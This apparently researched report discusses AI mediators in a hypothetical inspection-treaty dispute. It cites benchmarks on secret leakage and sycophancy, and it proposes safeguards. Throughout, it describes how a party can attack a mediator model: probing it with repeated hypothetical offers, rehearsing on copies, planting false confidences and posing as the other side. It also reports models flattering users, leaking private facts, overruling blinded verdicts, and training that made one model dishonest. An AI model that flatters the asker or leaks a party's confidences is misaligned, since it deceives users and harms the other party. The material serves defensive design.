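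A flattering mediator reveals less per answer. If it calls an offer worthwhile 80% of the time when the offer is worthwhile and 60% of the time when it isn't, each answer provides about 0.035 bits of information, and the search takes at least about 190 answers. A human mediator would lose patience long before the 190th question, but software acting for Astria could ask a model that many in an afternoon.

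The same errors mislead honest parties. A delegation that asks whether to offer 11 because it wants advice gets a wrong answer one time in four, and may drop an offer that would have ended the dispute. To be 95% sure, it would have to ask nine times and follow the majority, which looks like snooping. The mediator could stop parties from doing this by always giving the same answer to the same question. But then the honest party could never correct a mistake, and Astria could still ask about nearby figures. Deliberate errors would also give both parties a reason to ignore the mediator's warnings.

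### How small leaks add up

Differential privacy, a standard method for limiting what published answers reveal about secret data, provides a way to track how much those answers reveal in total. In its simplest form, it requires that a small change in the secret multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less an answer can reveal.

Suppose Astria thinks Belmark's limit is either 10 or 12, with equal probability, and asks about 11. With the error rate above, the mediator says yes 75% of the time if the limit is 12 and 25% of the time if it is 10. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Over several answers, the ratios multiply, so the ε values add. One yes raises the probability that the limit is 12 to 75%, two raise it to 90%, and three to 96%. For ten answers together to reveal no more than one does now, each could be right only about 53% of the time,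 barely better than chance.

A party's offers can reveal its confidential position, just as the mediator's answers can. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent that has a secret budget of $3,000 and bids $2,600, $2,850 and then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest where the bids will stop, even if the budget is encrypted.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three kinds of statistical model to predict the limit from the offers. The predictions were within 5% of the full range from the true limit in 82 to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. Adding random noise to the offers cut this to between 33 and 40%. But the noise also reduced the share of negotiations that succeeded from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching agreement took about 1.4 times as long. Without noise, the limit was unusually easy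 to predict, because the formula moved each offer steadily towards it and reached it in the last round. The simulated eavesdropper could also only watch the offers, and had trained its models only on offers without noise. A delegation that chose its questions and knew about the noise would probably do better.

A mediator that revises its proposals after every round reveals information in a similar way. If it suggests 7, then 9, then 9.5, both sides can guess what figure it is approaching.

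### What tests of AI agents have found

No published test seems to have measured how much a mediator model reveals about one party when the other party questions it. Most of the evidence is about agents, which represent one side and deal with the others directly.

For *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) built 200 negotiations over matters such as university admissions and shared budgets. Each had three to seven agents, and each agent held some facts it could share and some it should keep private. The private facts mattered to the outcome, so an agent couldn't ignore them. The agents exchanged messages and proposals for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 then judged which secrets a reader could infer. In one case, a commissioner's agent needed a quick deal because of a data centre it had to keep secret. It told the head of a power company that a very large project was coming and that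 the talks could not stall.

The researchers ran every negotiation with and without an instruction that listed the private items and the penalties for revealing them. The table shows the share of private information that leaked.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 4.1 |
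| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 5.4 |

The paper's text gives Gemini's reduction as 5.4 points, and its abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's leakage rate with the instruction, but the table lists that figure as the rate without the instruction. Either way, most of the leakage remained when an agent was told exactly what to hide. Most leaks were hints. With the instruction, Gemini hinted at 40.5% of its secrets and fully disclosed 10.2%. None of the agents was trying to extract secrets from the others, so a determined questioner might have learned more.

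Models have improved since then. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested an agent that pursued a task for its user while the other party probed for exploitable facts. A separate model that had seen only the conversation then tried to reconstruct those facts from a single reply. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% of the facts, weighted by how damaging each one was, and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. An instruction to reason about loyalty before replying lowered GPT-5.5's figure to 16.3% but raised Claude's slightly, to 12.5%. These rates are for one reply, and a private session can contain dozens.

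After training, the agents that still leaked did so mostly by supporting a legitimate request with a private fact that nobody had asked for. A mediator could do the same by telling Astria that 11 is a sensible offer "given the pressure Belmark is under at home".

### Whether secrecy has to cost helpfulness

Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine failed in fewer than 20% of trials, through a mixture of leaks and needless refusals. Three others, including GPT-5, failed in 54 to 75%, almost always because they refused reasonable requests from their own user. Instructing these three to treat the other party as an untrustworthy stranger did not help. Li and Shi also tried several ways of training small models, but every gain in secrecy reduced helpfulness, or the reverse. They suspect that the trade-off is built into the task.

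They cite a similar experience at Anthropic, which reported in its system card that training Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off is less rigid. They trained small models against an opponent that tried to infer the models' secrets, and rewarded the models for both secrecy and progress on the task. Leakage by the open-weight model Qwen3-4B fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, while its score for advancing the user's task rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. On Li and Shi's benchmark, the trained Qwen3-4B ignored 11.1% of legitimate requests and leaked in 10.2% of trials, compared with 29.6% and 12.0% for the larger model that Li and Shi had trained. A leak rate of about one in ten is still too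 high for a party with only one number to protect.

Learning the other side's secrets does not always help a negotiator much. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, and some of them had a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than without it and the buyer did better, because the seller used the information to accommodate the buyer. This may reassure Belmark if Astria leaves its bargaining to a similar agent, but not if human officials do the bargaining.

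### Assistants that serve several people at once

A mediator is closer to an assistant with several users who have different rights to information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in this role. In the most relevant task, the model guarded a confidential record, such as a salary database, that only some users were allowed to see. Other users tried to obtain it by claiming false authority or using role-play. One score measured how well the model kept the record from unauthorised users, and another measured how well it served authorised ones.

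| Model | Privacy score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything secret but often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, did well on both measures, so a model can protect secrets and still be useful. Privacy also declined over repeated rounds, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Testing each question once, in a fresh session, would miss this decline.

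Even this test is easier than mediation, because the guard only had to decide who could see the record. A mediator must use Belmark's limit to find a proposal while hiding that limit from Astria. The benchmark also doesn't measure what a user could infer from a hint or the pattern of refusals.

Joint sessions add to the risk of a leak. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave an assistant private information about one employee and had it answer a colleague's question, either privately or in a group chat. GPT-5.5 leaked the information in 14.2% of private conversations and 26.7% of group ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. The five small models with published weights leaked it in 57% to 70% of group conversations. The assistant acted for one employee rather than mediating, but the result suggests that governments that run a small model themselves to keep secrets from a foreign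 company might expose those secrets to the other delegation.

### How human mediators handle confidences

Human mediators face the same questions. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, forbid a mediator to pass on anything from a private session "directly or indirectly", and so even to hint at it, without the speaker's consent.

Many mediators end each caucus by asking what they may repeat. Some keep everything secret unless the party releases it, while others feel free to share whatever the party hasn't objected to sharing. Secrecy by default is safer for a mediator model, since a party's information stays confidential even if it forgets to object. Human mediators also disguise where an idea came from. If Belmark has hinted that it could go to 10, the mediator may ask both sides what they would say to 10, as if the idea were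 new.

In a law journal post titled *AI Mediation — Ethically Questionable?*, Steven Nappi (2025) argues that AI cannot guarantee the confidentiality on which mediation rests. He quotes a 1986 warning that, without confidentiality, a party with more knowledge or resources could use mediation as a "discovery device" to gather evidence for a later lawsuit. He also notes that human mediators can face sanctions for breaching their duty of neutrality.

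Human mediators surely leak too, through a raised eyebrow or a pause, but nobody seems to have measured how often, so it would be premature to say that AI mediators are worse. But a human who hears a fourth question about a slightly different number will probably realise that the delegation is trying to learn the other side's position. A delegation also can't practise on a copy of a human mediator, as it might with an AI, until it finds a question that reveals the position.

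### Withholding secrets from the mediator

The surest defence is a mediator that never learns the other side's secrets. The preparation system in Bergen and Kraus's *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) talks to only one party, so it has no secrets to leak to that party, but it also cannot find trade-offs that depend on what the other party wants. If Astria cares most about short notice and Belmark about the number of visits, someone has to know both facts to suggest fewer visits at shorter notice.

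Item-by-item permission is a compromise. Belmark labels each thing it says as something the mediator may repeat, may use without repeating, or must ignore when dealing with Astria. Belmark might let the mediator say that it is flexible about notice periods, but require the mediator to ignore its limit on visits. The label that allows use without repetition is the risky one, because Astria can infer information from the proposals it shapes. Labelling also takes work, and a cautious party will release too little for the mediator to help much.

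These labels are only reliable if software enforces them by removing forbidden items before the model sees the conversation. Telling the model to be discreet is a weaker safeguard and can backfire. In *AgentSocialBench* (2026), instructions that taught agents how to describe sensitive information in more general terms led them to discuss it more.

### Refusing in the same way every time

A uniform refusal is a fixed sentence that the mediator gives to every question about the other side's position, even when the questioner has guessed wrong or the mediator doesn't know the answer. Li and Shi recommend general wording because a specific refusal, such as declining to share someone's medical history, reveals that such a history exists.

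Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Suppose a payroll database gives the highest salary in any group but refuses if the answer would expose one person's pay. It reports that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carla is 90,000. Someone then asks about Ann and Bob alone, and the database refuses. The refusal reveals that Carla earns 90,000, because if Ann or Bob earned that much, the database could have answered without exposing anyone's pay. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the system should decide whether to refuse using only what the questioner already knows. The questioner could then predict the refusal, so it reveals nothing new. The drawback is that the system must also refuse some questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

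A mediator can follow the same principle by deciding whether a question is permissible before it consults Belmark's file. Many filters instead check the reply after it is written. *Harness-MU* (2026), a set of controls for assistants with several users, replaces any reply that contains the protected text with a standard apology. This works for a password, but if the protected text is "12", Astria can ask the mediator to comment on 11, 12, 13 and 14 in turn, and the apology will appear only for 12. The filter would also let through a remark that Belmark would probably be happy with 11.

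Uniform refusals hurt honest parties as well. If Astria is about to demand 13 and Belmark would walk out on hearing it, the mediator can't warn Astria.

### Limiting hypothetical questions

The parties can also limit how many hypothetical offers each side may ask the mediator about. Two truthful answers narrow a range only from 100 to 25, and two answers that are each wrong a quarter of the time give less than half a bit of information in total. The limit has to cover the whole delegation and every wording of the question. Otherwise Astria will open a new session or ask what Belmark's newspapers would think of 13. The limit also restricts legitimate exploration, because a treaty that covers numbers, notice periods, sites and equipment has thousands of possible combinations, and a mediator that may discuss only two of them privately is unlikely to find a good one.

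Requiring every hypothetical offer to be a real one, which binds the party that makes it if the other side would accept, protects Belmark only if failed offers are penalized or limited in number. Otherwise, Astria could start at 20 and work down. The first yes would come at 12, the most that Belmark would accept, and Astria would be happy to be bound by that offer.

### Sealed bids and secure computation

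With sealed simultaneous bids, each side submits its limit without seeing the other's and learns only whether the two limits overlap. If Astria enters 8 and Belmark enters 12, both learn that a deal is possible. If the bids don't overlap, neither side learns how far apart they were.

The parties can do this without trusting anyone with their confidential positions. In secure computation, their computers exchange encrypted values to work out an agreed result without revealing either party's input to the other. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes such a check for a buyer's and a seller's price limits. The check takes about 120 milliseconds on a fast device and raised the success rate by 8% by ending hopeless negotiations at once. Work in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support*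 (2025) extends secure computation to large negotiations over several linked issues, with acceptable speed.

Even when the inputs are encrypted, a party can infer the other side's position from the results. If the parties can repeat the check, Astria can enter 16, then 14, then 13, and use the truthful yes or no it gets each time to narrow down the other side's limit. The check should therefore run once, or a fixed number of times, with bids that neither side can withdraw. Even then, the parties have a reason to exaggerate, as in the theory of misreporting, so they may be told that no deal exists when one does. If the system also announces the midpoint as the agreed number, each side can use it and its own bid to calculate the other's bid. That does little harm to this year's treaty but could matter when the parties renegotiate.

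Secure computation also needs a precise rule. It can compare 8 with 12, but it cannot assess a three-page explanation of why Belmark's parliament distrusts foreign inspectors. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model for such tasks. The model runs in a sealed environment, keeps no memory afterwards, and can output only what the parties have agreed in advance. For example, to determine which of two people is richer without revealing either fortune, the model reads both figures and may answer only "first" or "second".

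Restricting a mediator's output limits how much it can leak, even if the model is sycophantic. A yes or no can reveal at most one bit, and a whole number from 1 to 20 at most about 4.3 bits. A mediator that could say only "a deal looks possible" or "no deal looks possible" could read both sides' confidential files without being able to hint at the details. But it also couldn't explain itself, calm anyone down or suggest a trade, so it could supplement a mediator that talks but not replace one. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the approach lacks the mathematical guarantees of cryptography and that current hardware only partly supports it. For instance, the time the model takes to answer might reveal information.

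### Planting false confidences

A party can also exploit a leaky mediator by giving it a false limit to leak. Belmark can tell the mediator in confidence that its parliament would reject anything above 9. Astria then asks whether 11 is worth proposing, the mediator discourages it, and further questions lead Astria to 9. Astria would have suspected a bluff if Belmark had stated this limit to it directly. Because Astria believes it has extracted a secret, it may accept 9 when it could have had 10 or more. Belmark has said nothing in public, so it can drop the claim later without embarrassment.

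Kydd argues that a party has the same reason to bluff to a mediator as to its opponent. His argument is stronger here because Belmark can rehearse. It can give a false limit to a copy of the mediator, question the copy as Astria would, and choose the wording that produces the most convincing leak. Once Astria suspects this, it can no longer trust what it extracts from the mediator, and the leak misleads both the mediator and Astria without helping either find a deal.

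False information given in confidence can also distort the mediator's judgement. The nearest evidence comes from the other half of *Loyal Agents*, in which Huang and colleagues mixed manipulative material, such as invented endorsements and false urgency, into the information agents used to make decisions. In 87.9% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that the genuine evidence supported, and GPT-5.5 did so in 84.1%. Instructing the agents to reason about loyalty lowered both figures slightly. Some of the mistakes came from misreading genuine evidence rather than from the planted material. The agents were also advising a single user, whereas a mediator expects each party to tell it things that the other would dispute.

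Uniform refusals and restricted outputs also protect against this trick, because they keep the mediator from passing on any hints, including false ones. When Belmark wants the mediator to convey something, the mediator should attribute it openly ("Belmark says that its parliament would reject more than 9"), so that Astria can treat it as a claim and ask for evidence. If the mediator notices that Belmark gave a limit of 9 in March and 12 in May, it can ask Belmark to explain the change and can stop relying on either number, but it cannot warn Astria without breaking its promise of confidentiality.

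## Designing answers that do not depend on who is asking

Uniform refusals and restricted outputs protect secrets, but a mediator model still has to answer some questions on the merits, and its answer should be the same whichever delegation asks. Designers can instruct the model not to favour its user, add a second model to check its messages, hide from the model who is asking, or have it assess a demand only after hearing both sides. Instructions and checks are easy to add but weak. Hiding the asker and hearing both sides are much stronger, but they have to be used together.

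### Instructing the model not to take sides

One quick safeguard is to instruct the AI to check the user's assumptions and challenge weak reasoning, as *Resisting Sycophancy*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, suggests. The post warns that AI tools don't always comply, especially in long or emotional conversations.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested how well such instructions work. They created 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or an inheritance, each with two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The model always saw both accounts in full, and the prompts for each dispute varied only in which account was labelled "my side" and which came first. The model had to answer each of the resulting 240 prompts with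 one word, "You" or "Them".

The researchers measured each model's leaning in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero logits means even odds, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 2.2 logits corresponds to a probability of 90% and 4.6 to 99%. Moving the label "my side" from one party to the other shifted Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights, by an average of 16.1 logits towards the user's side, and GPT-4.1 by 9.3. In an evenly balanced dispute, GPT-4.1 would therefore start about 4.7 logits, half its shift, in favour of whoever was asking. It would side with the asker 99% of the time, whether that was Astria or Belmark.

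Giving the model both sides is therefore not enough when the user openly represents one of them. Suttle and Lillis did not test this case. The shift does not reverse every verdict, since GPT-4.1 would still pick the other party if the facts favoured that party by more than 4.7 logits. The model had to answer in one word, so it could not give answers such as "you both have a point".

Christian and Mazor then tried three instructions, none of which brought Qwen's shift below 11 logits. GPT-4.1 still shifted by 2.5 to 6.6 logits when told to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic, it shifted against the user by 5.9 logits. The table converts these averages into the chance that GPT-4.1 would back Astria's position in an evenly balanced dispute.

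| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | If Astria calls the position its own | If Astria calls it the other side's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| Ignore who the user is, or answer as if you didn't know | 78% to 96% | 4% to 22% |
| Don't be sycophantic | 5% | 95% |

Both models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest recent test is by Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In spring 2026 they gave four models 1,000 conflicts from Reddit. Each conflict came in two versions, one told by the person the forum had cleared and one from the viewpoint of the person at fault. Each model received one version at a time and had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators of the same conflict,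 through the developer API and through the consumer chatbot.

| Model | Cleared both, developer interface | Cleared both, consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Some of this may come from a general reluctance to blame anyone. Even so, if two opposed delegations each told their own story, the chatbot would quite often tell both that they were in the right. The large gaps between the two columns also mean that one can predict little about how a product will behave from the name of the model it is built on. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the chatbots caused the gaps. Hidden instructions may be one cause, and anyone who builds a mediator will write their own instructions.

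### Why a bias against the asker is no safer

A mediator that leans against its user cannot flatter anyone, but a delegation that knows about the bias can still exploit it by posing as the other side.

Suppose the merits alone give Astria's demand for 12 inspections log-odds of s, and the mediator adds b to any position the user claims as its own. If Astria presents the demand as its own, the log-odds are s + b. If it presents the demand as the other side's, they are s − b. Astria can choose the wording that gives the larger result, s + |b|, so a negative b is as useful to it as a positive one of the same size. Astria can gain from this choice unless b is zero.

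Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic would therefore reward a delegation for lying about which side it was on. The delegation would win 95% of evenly balanced disputes if it lied and 5% if it told the truth.

On a public copy of the mediator, Astria can claim to be Belmark. In the official talks it has to log in as itself, but it can still present the number it wants as Belmark's proposal by writing, "The other side has floated 12 inspections. Would we be wrong to refuse?" If the mediator defends the absent party, Astria gets an endorsement of 12. Verifying logins doesn't prevent this, and software can detect it only by comparing the query with a record of what each side has proposed.

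Models can also overcorrect without any instruction. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked four models to settle factual bets. All four tended to favour the user when nobody else stood to lose. When the user had bet against a friend, so that one of them had to lose, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a Mistral model leaned towards the friend. These models are old too, but a mediated dispute always has another party who may lose. All four models also favoured whichever answer came last, and they were more inclined to agree with the user when the user's opinion came last.

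The label can affect evidence differently from opinions. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small models a note that could correct a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B corrected 54% of its wrong answers on average when the note was presented as a reference, but only 40% when the same note began with "I think". The other three models' rates also fell, by 7 to 15 percentage points. With a mediator like this, Astria should state its opinions as its own and submit its evidence as an anonymous reference document.

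A mediator can be exploited even if its bias averages zero across disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user in most of Christian and Mazor's disputes but leaned against the user in a minority. A delegation needs to win only its own dispute, and it can test a copy of the model beforehand to find the direction of the model's bias in that dispute. A specification should therefore require the verdict in each dispute to stay the same when the parties' labels change. Requiring the mediator to disagree with its users more often could change the average without removing the bias in individual disputes.

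### When resisting the user means ignoring evidence

A mediator can also become less sycophantic by becoming stubborn. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked four recent models factual questions and suggested answers that contradicted the models' own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions that came from the user and 27% of those that came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore deferred to users far less than Sonnet 5 did, but it also rejected most suggestions from trustworthy sources.

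Prompts against sycophancy had a similar effect within a single model. They mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept answers from trustworthy sources. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). A mediator with such a prompt might resist Astria's insistence on 12 inspections but also give too little weight to an inspector's report.

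Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off in training. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers under pressure 33 percentage points less often after it was trained to hold its ground, but it also corrected wrong answers in response to evidence about 50 points less often. Training it both to hold its ground and to respond to evidence avoided most of this loss, although each of the four models still showed a trade-off on at least one of the four datasets.

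### Adding a critic

A critic is a second model that reads each of the mediator's messages before the user does and can send it back for revision. Bergen and Kraus tested one in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, with GPT-4o as both mediator and critic. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a negotiation with two fictional flatmates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a professional human mediator.

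The AI affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students also rated how important each issue was to them, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the humans. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as positions hardening with the AI and softening with the humans, but their groups were small, and they report no significance test for the difference. In the much larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, a sycophantic chatbot instead had a moderating effect, although that experiment measured decisions, not how much people cared about an issue.

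The critic rejected only 2.6% of the messages. A single encouraging remark is harmless, so a critic that judges messages one at a time will approve each one and miss the pattern of encouragement.

For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the mediator to affirm less, to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a flatmate saw things completely differently. They also gave the critic stricter criteria. The critic now intervened in 22.2% of messages, and affirmation fell to 16.8%. Because they changed both prompts at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic. The students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. Without importance ratings, it is also unclear whether positions still hardened.

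A mediator that gives less praise isn't necessarily less biased, because praise is a matter of tone. A mediator could tell Astria that its argument about past concealment is weak and its figures are out of date, but still recommend the 12 inspections Astria wants. Conversely, a good human mediator may praise both parties warmly without favouring either.

A model's tone and its verdicts can diverge widely. In Klem and Peters's data, ChatGPT-5.3 had a more validating tone than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but was much more consistent in its verdicts. Through the developer interface, ChatGPT validated the user in 96% of open-ended answers to people whom Reddit had judged to be at fault, compared with 89% for DeepSeek. But ChatGPT cleared both narrators of the same conflict in only 20% of cases, compared with 82% for DeepSeek. A model scored the answers for validation and agreed only moderately with human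 raters, but a gap this large is unlikely to be a scoring error.

A critic would be more useful if it had something definite to check. Software could submit every request for an assessment twice, swapping the parties' labels the second time, and the critic could block the answer if both verdicts favoured the same label. This would double the cost of an assessment, which is small. It would catch favouritism towards the asker but not a mistake that appears in both answers. The critic also could not notice a fact that Astria had left out, because it would be reading the same one-sided account as the mediator.

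### Hiding who is asking

Blinding hides which party is asking, so the model has no way to favour that party. Christian and Mazor did this by replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels that used randomly chosen letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".

Christian and Mazor then showed the blinded verdict to the original model, whose prompt still identified the user, and let it give the final answer. This reduced sycophancy more than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not, and the figures for Qwen were 94% and 89%. They call this difference "knowing sycophancy", because the model had an unbiased answer and sometimes overruled it for the user's benefit.

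The model that talks to Astria can request a blinded assessment, but Astria should receive it word for word, without that model's edits. The model can explain the assessment afterwards, though it may soften the message. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives an example of such softening, in which a juror boasts of having pushed a jury towards a verdict that sent a man to prison for 18 years. A model that had to evaluate the story's narrator called this highly unethical, but it was gentler when the user told the same story as their own.

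Blinding also requires a fresh session. In a related experiment on race and gender bias, Christian and Mazor put a redacted version of a case into the same conversation as the original and told the model to consider only the redacted one. GPT-4.1's answers then differed from those of a truly blinded copy by 7.3 logits on average, compared with 3.9 without this step.

Models also do not reliably remove identifying details. When GPT-4.1 wrote requests to a blinded copy of itself, it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender in 18% to 33% of the requests, depending on the instruction. Qwen did so in 65% to 78%. A fixed form with no field for the asker's identity is safer than asking a model to delete that information.

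### What blinding cannot hide

If Astria writes the whole brief, removing its name achieves little, because only Astria would argue for more inspections of Belmark's plants. The brief's language, its legal terms or a satellite photograph that only Astria's intelligence service could have taken may also reveal the author. Software could translate and paraphrase every brief into a neutral style, but a paraphrase can change the meaning of a treaty clause, and removing the photograph may discard the best evidence in the case. No published experiment seems to have measured how often models identify a party from such clues. Astria could also deliberately identify itself by including a phrase such as "as our ministers have said".

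The claims in the brief still influence the model somewhat even if it doesn't know who made them. Shapira and colleagues found that models also followed wrong answers attributed to a neutral third party, though less often than those attributed to the user. They followed wrong answers attributed to credible sources much more often. Changing "we believe" to "one party believes" therefore helps somewhat, but changing it to "experts believe" would make the problem worse. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference.

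The main limit of blinding is that it does not make a one-sided account balanced. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems as legal advisers, found that models often start from a client's account and legal framing and use their knowledge of the law to support it. The resulting advice looks professional but rests on an account that nobody has checked. A blinded mediator that reads only Astria's brief has no other account to start from.

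### Waiting until both sides have spoken

A joint brief solves much of this, because it separates the question of who holds a position from the question of who is asking. The mediator can know perfectly well that Astria wants 12 inspections and Belmark wants 4 without knowing which of them requested the assessment. For this to work, every request has to look the same. A practical design has five parts:

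- Each side submits a statement up to a fixed length, sees the other's, and may reply once.
- The overseer, not a delegation, submits the brief, with randomly assigned letters in place of the parties' names.
- A fresh copy of the model, with no access to any private session, writes the assessment.
- The software runs the brief in both orders and reports the question as too close to call if the verdict changes.
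- Both delegations receive the same text at the same time.

Sending every assessment to both sides may matter most. The model then has no single user to please, and neither side can present the answer as a private endorsement. Because the model has seen only what both parties have already read, it also cannot leak either side's private limit.

Some problems remain. The side with better advocates still has an advantage, as Suttle and Lillis's experiment showed. Neither side will mention a fact that embarrasses both. In a real dispute, the model may recognise the two states even when letters replace their names, and it may have learned a preference for one of them from its training data. Swapping the labels would not reveal such a preference, because the model would still identify the favoured state from the facts of the case.

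Belmark could also withhold its statement to block an assessment it expected to go against it. Waiting for the statement would give Belmark a veto, but going ahead without it would give Astria the one-sided assessment the rule was meant to prevent. One compromise is to set a deadline, after which the overseer fills in Belmark's position from its public statements and a note at the top of the assessment discloses this. Belmark would then usually do better by making its own case than by staying silent.

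### What developers do in training

The design of the mediator matters less if the underlying model is already even-handed, and developers do try to reduce sycophancy. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to avoid sycophancy and flattery. According to the passage that Willison quotes, the company's sycophancy classifier checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, gives praise in proportion to merit and speaks frankly. These are good standards for an adviser with one user, but none of them tests whether two users on opposite sides of a dispute would get the same answer.

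In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the sources of sycophancy in three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In a dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the Community Alignment dataset, which samples annotators from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so raters may not reward flattery as much as the usual explanation of sycophancy assumes.

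Quarrels could be an exception. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters, and checking and reweighting the data beforehand so that training doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting.

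Further evidence suggests that raters' preferences are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed SmolLM3, a small model with published weights, through its training. The model validated 5% of the Reddit writers whom the forum had judged to be at fault before it learned from example conversations, and 62% afterwards. Training on preferences then lowered the figure to 52%.

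*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a constraint that prevents preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before, while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible. In the earlier illustration, the constraint would in effect subtract 0.2 from the agreeable answer's score, bringing its share back from 88% to 50%. But it would not remove sycophancy that the model had already learned from example conversations, as SmolLM3 apparently had.

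Developers increasingly use models instead of people to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a grading model favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Training a small Llama model with graders that emphasised these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training it with graders that played them down. The effect is modest, but mediators are at particular risk because a company training one would probably choose the same values.

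Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Including earlier conversation raised it too, even when that conversation was with somebody else. A mediator that remembers months of sessions with Astria's delegation may therefore become more agreeable towards it. The model that talks to the delegations needs some of that memory, but the copy that assesses the joint brief should start each time without any profile or history.

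## Testing the mediator against a party that wants to win

A specification can require blinding, joint briefs and uniform refusals, but the parties won't know whether these safeguards work until someone has tried hard to get round them. Published sycophancy scores are a poor substitute for this testing because they measure how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts, while a delegation will look for whichever prompt sways the mediator.

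### What an average score leaves out

In one benchmark that *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses, the user always describes their background and beliefs, makes an argument and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs.

Other researchers vary the wording and average the results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) challenged a model's answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. The more aggressive challenges won more agreement. Averaging keeps the results from depending on a single wording, but a delegation would use the wording that worked best. Suppose a mediator backs Astria's demand in half of its answers to the joint brief. Astria tries 20 other wordings, of which 19 make no difference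 and one raises the figure to 90%. The average framing gain across the 20 wordings is 2 percentage points, but Astria gains 40 by using the best one.

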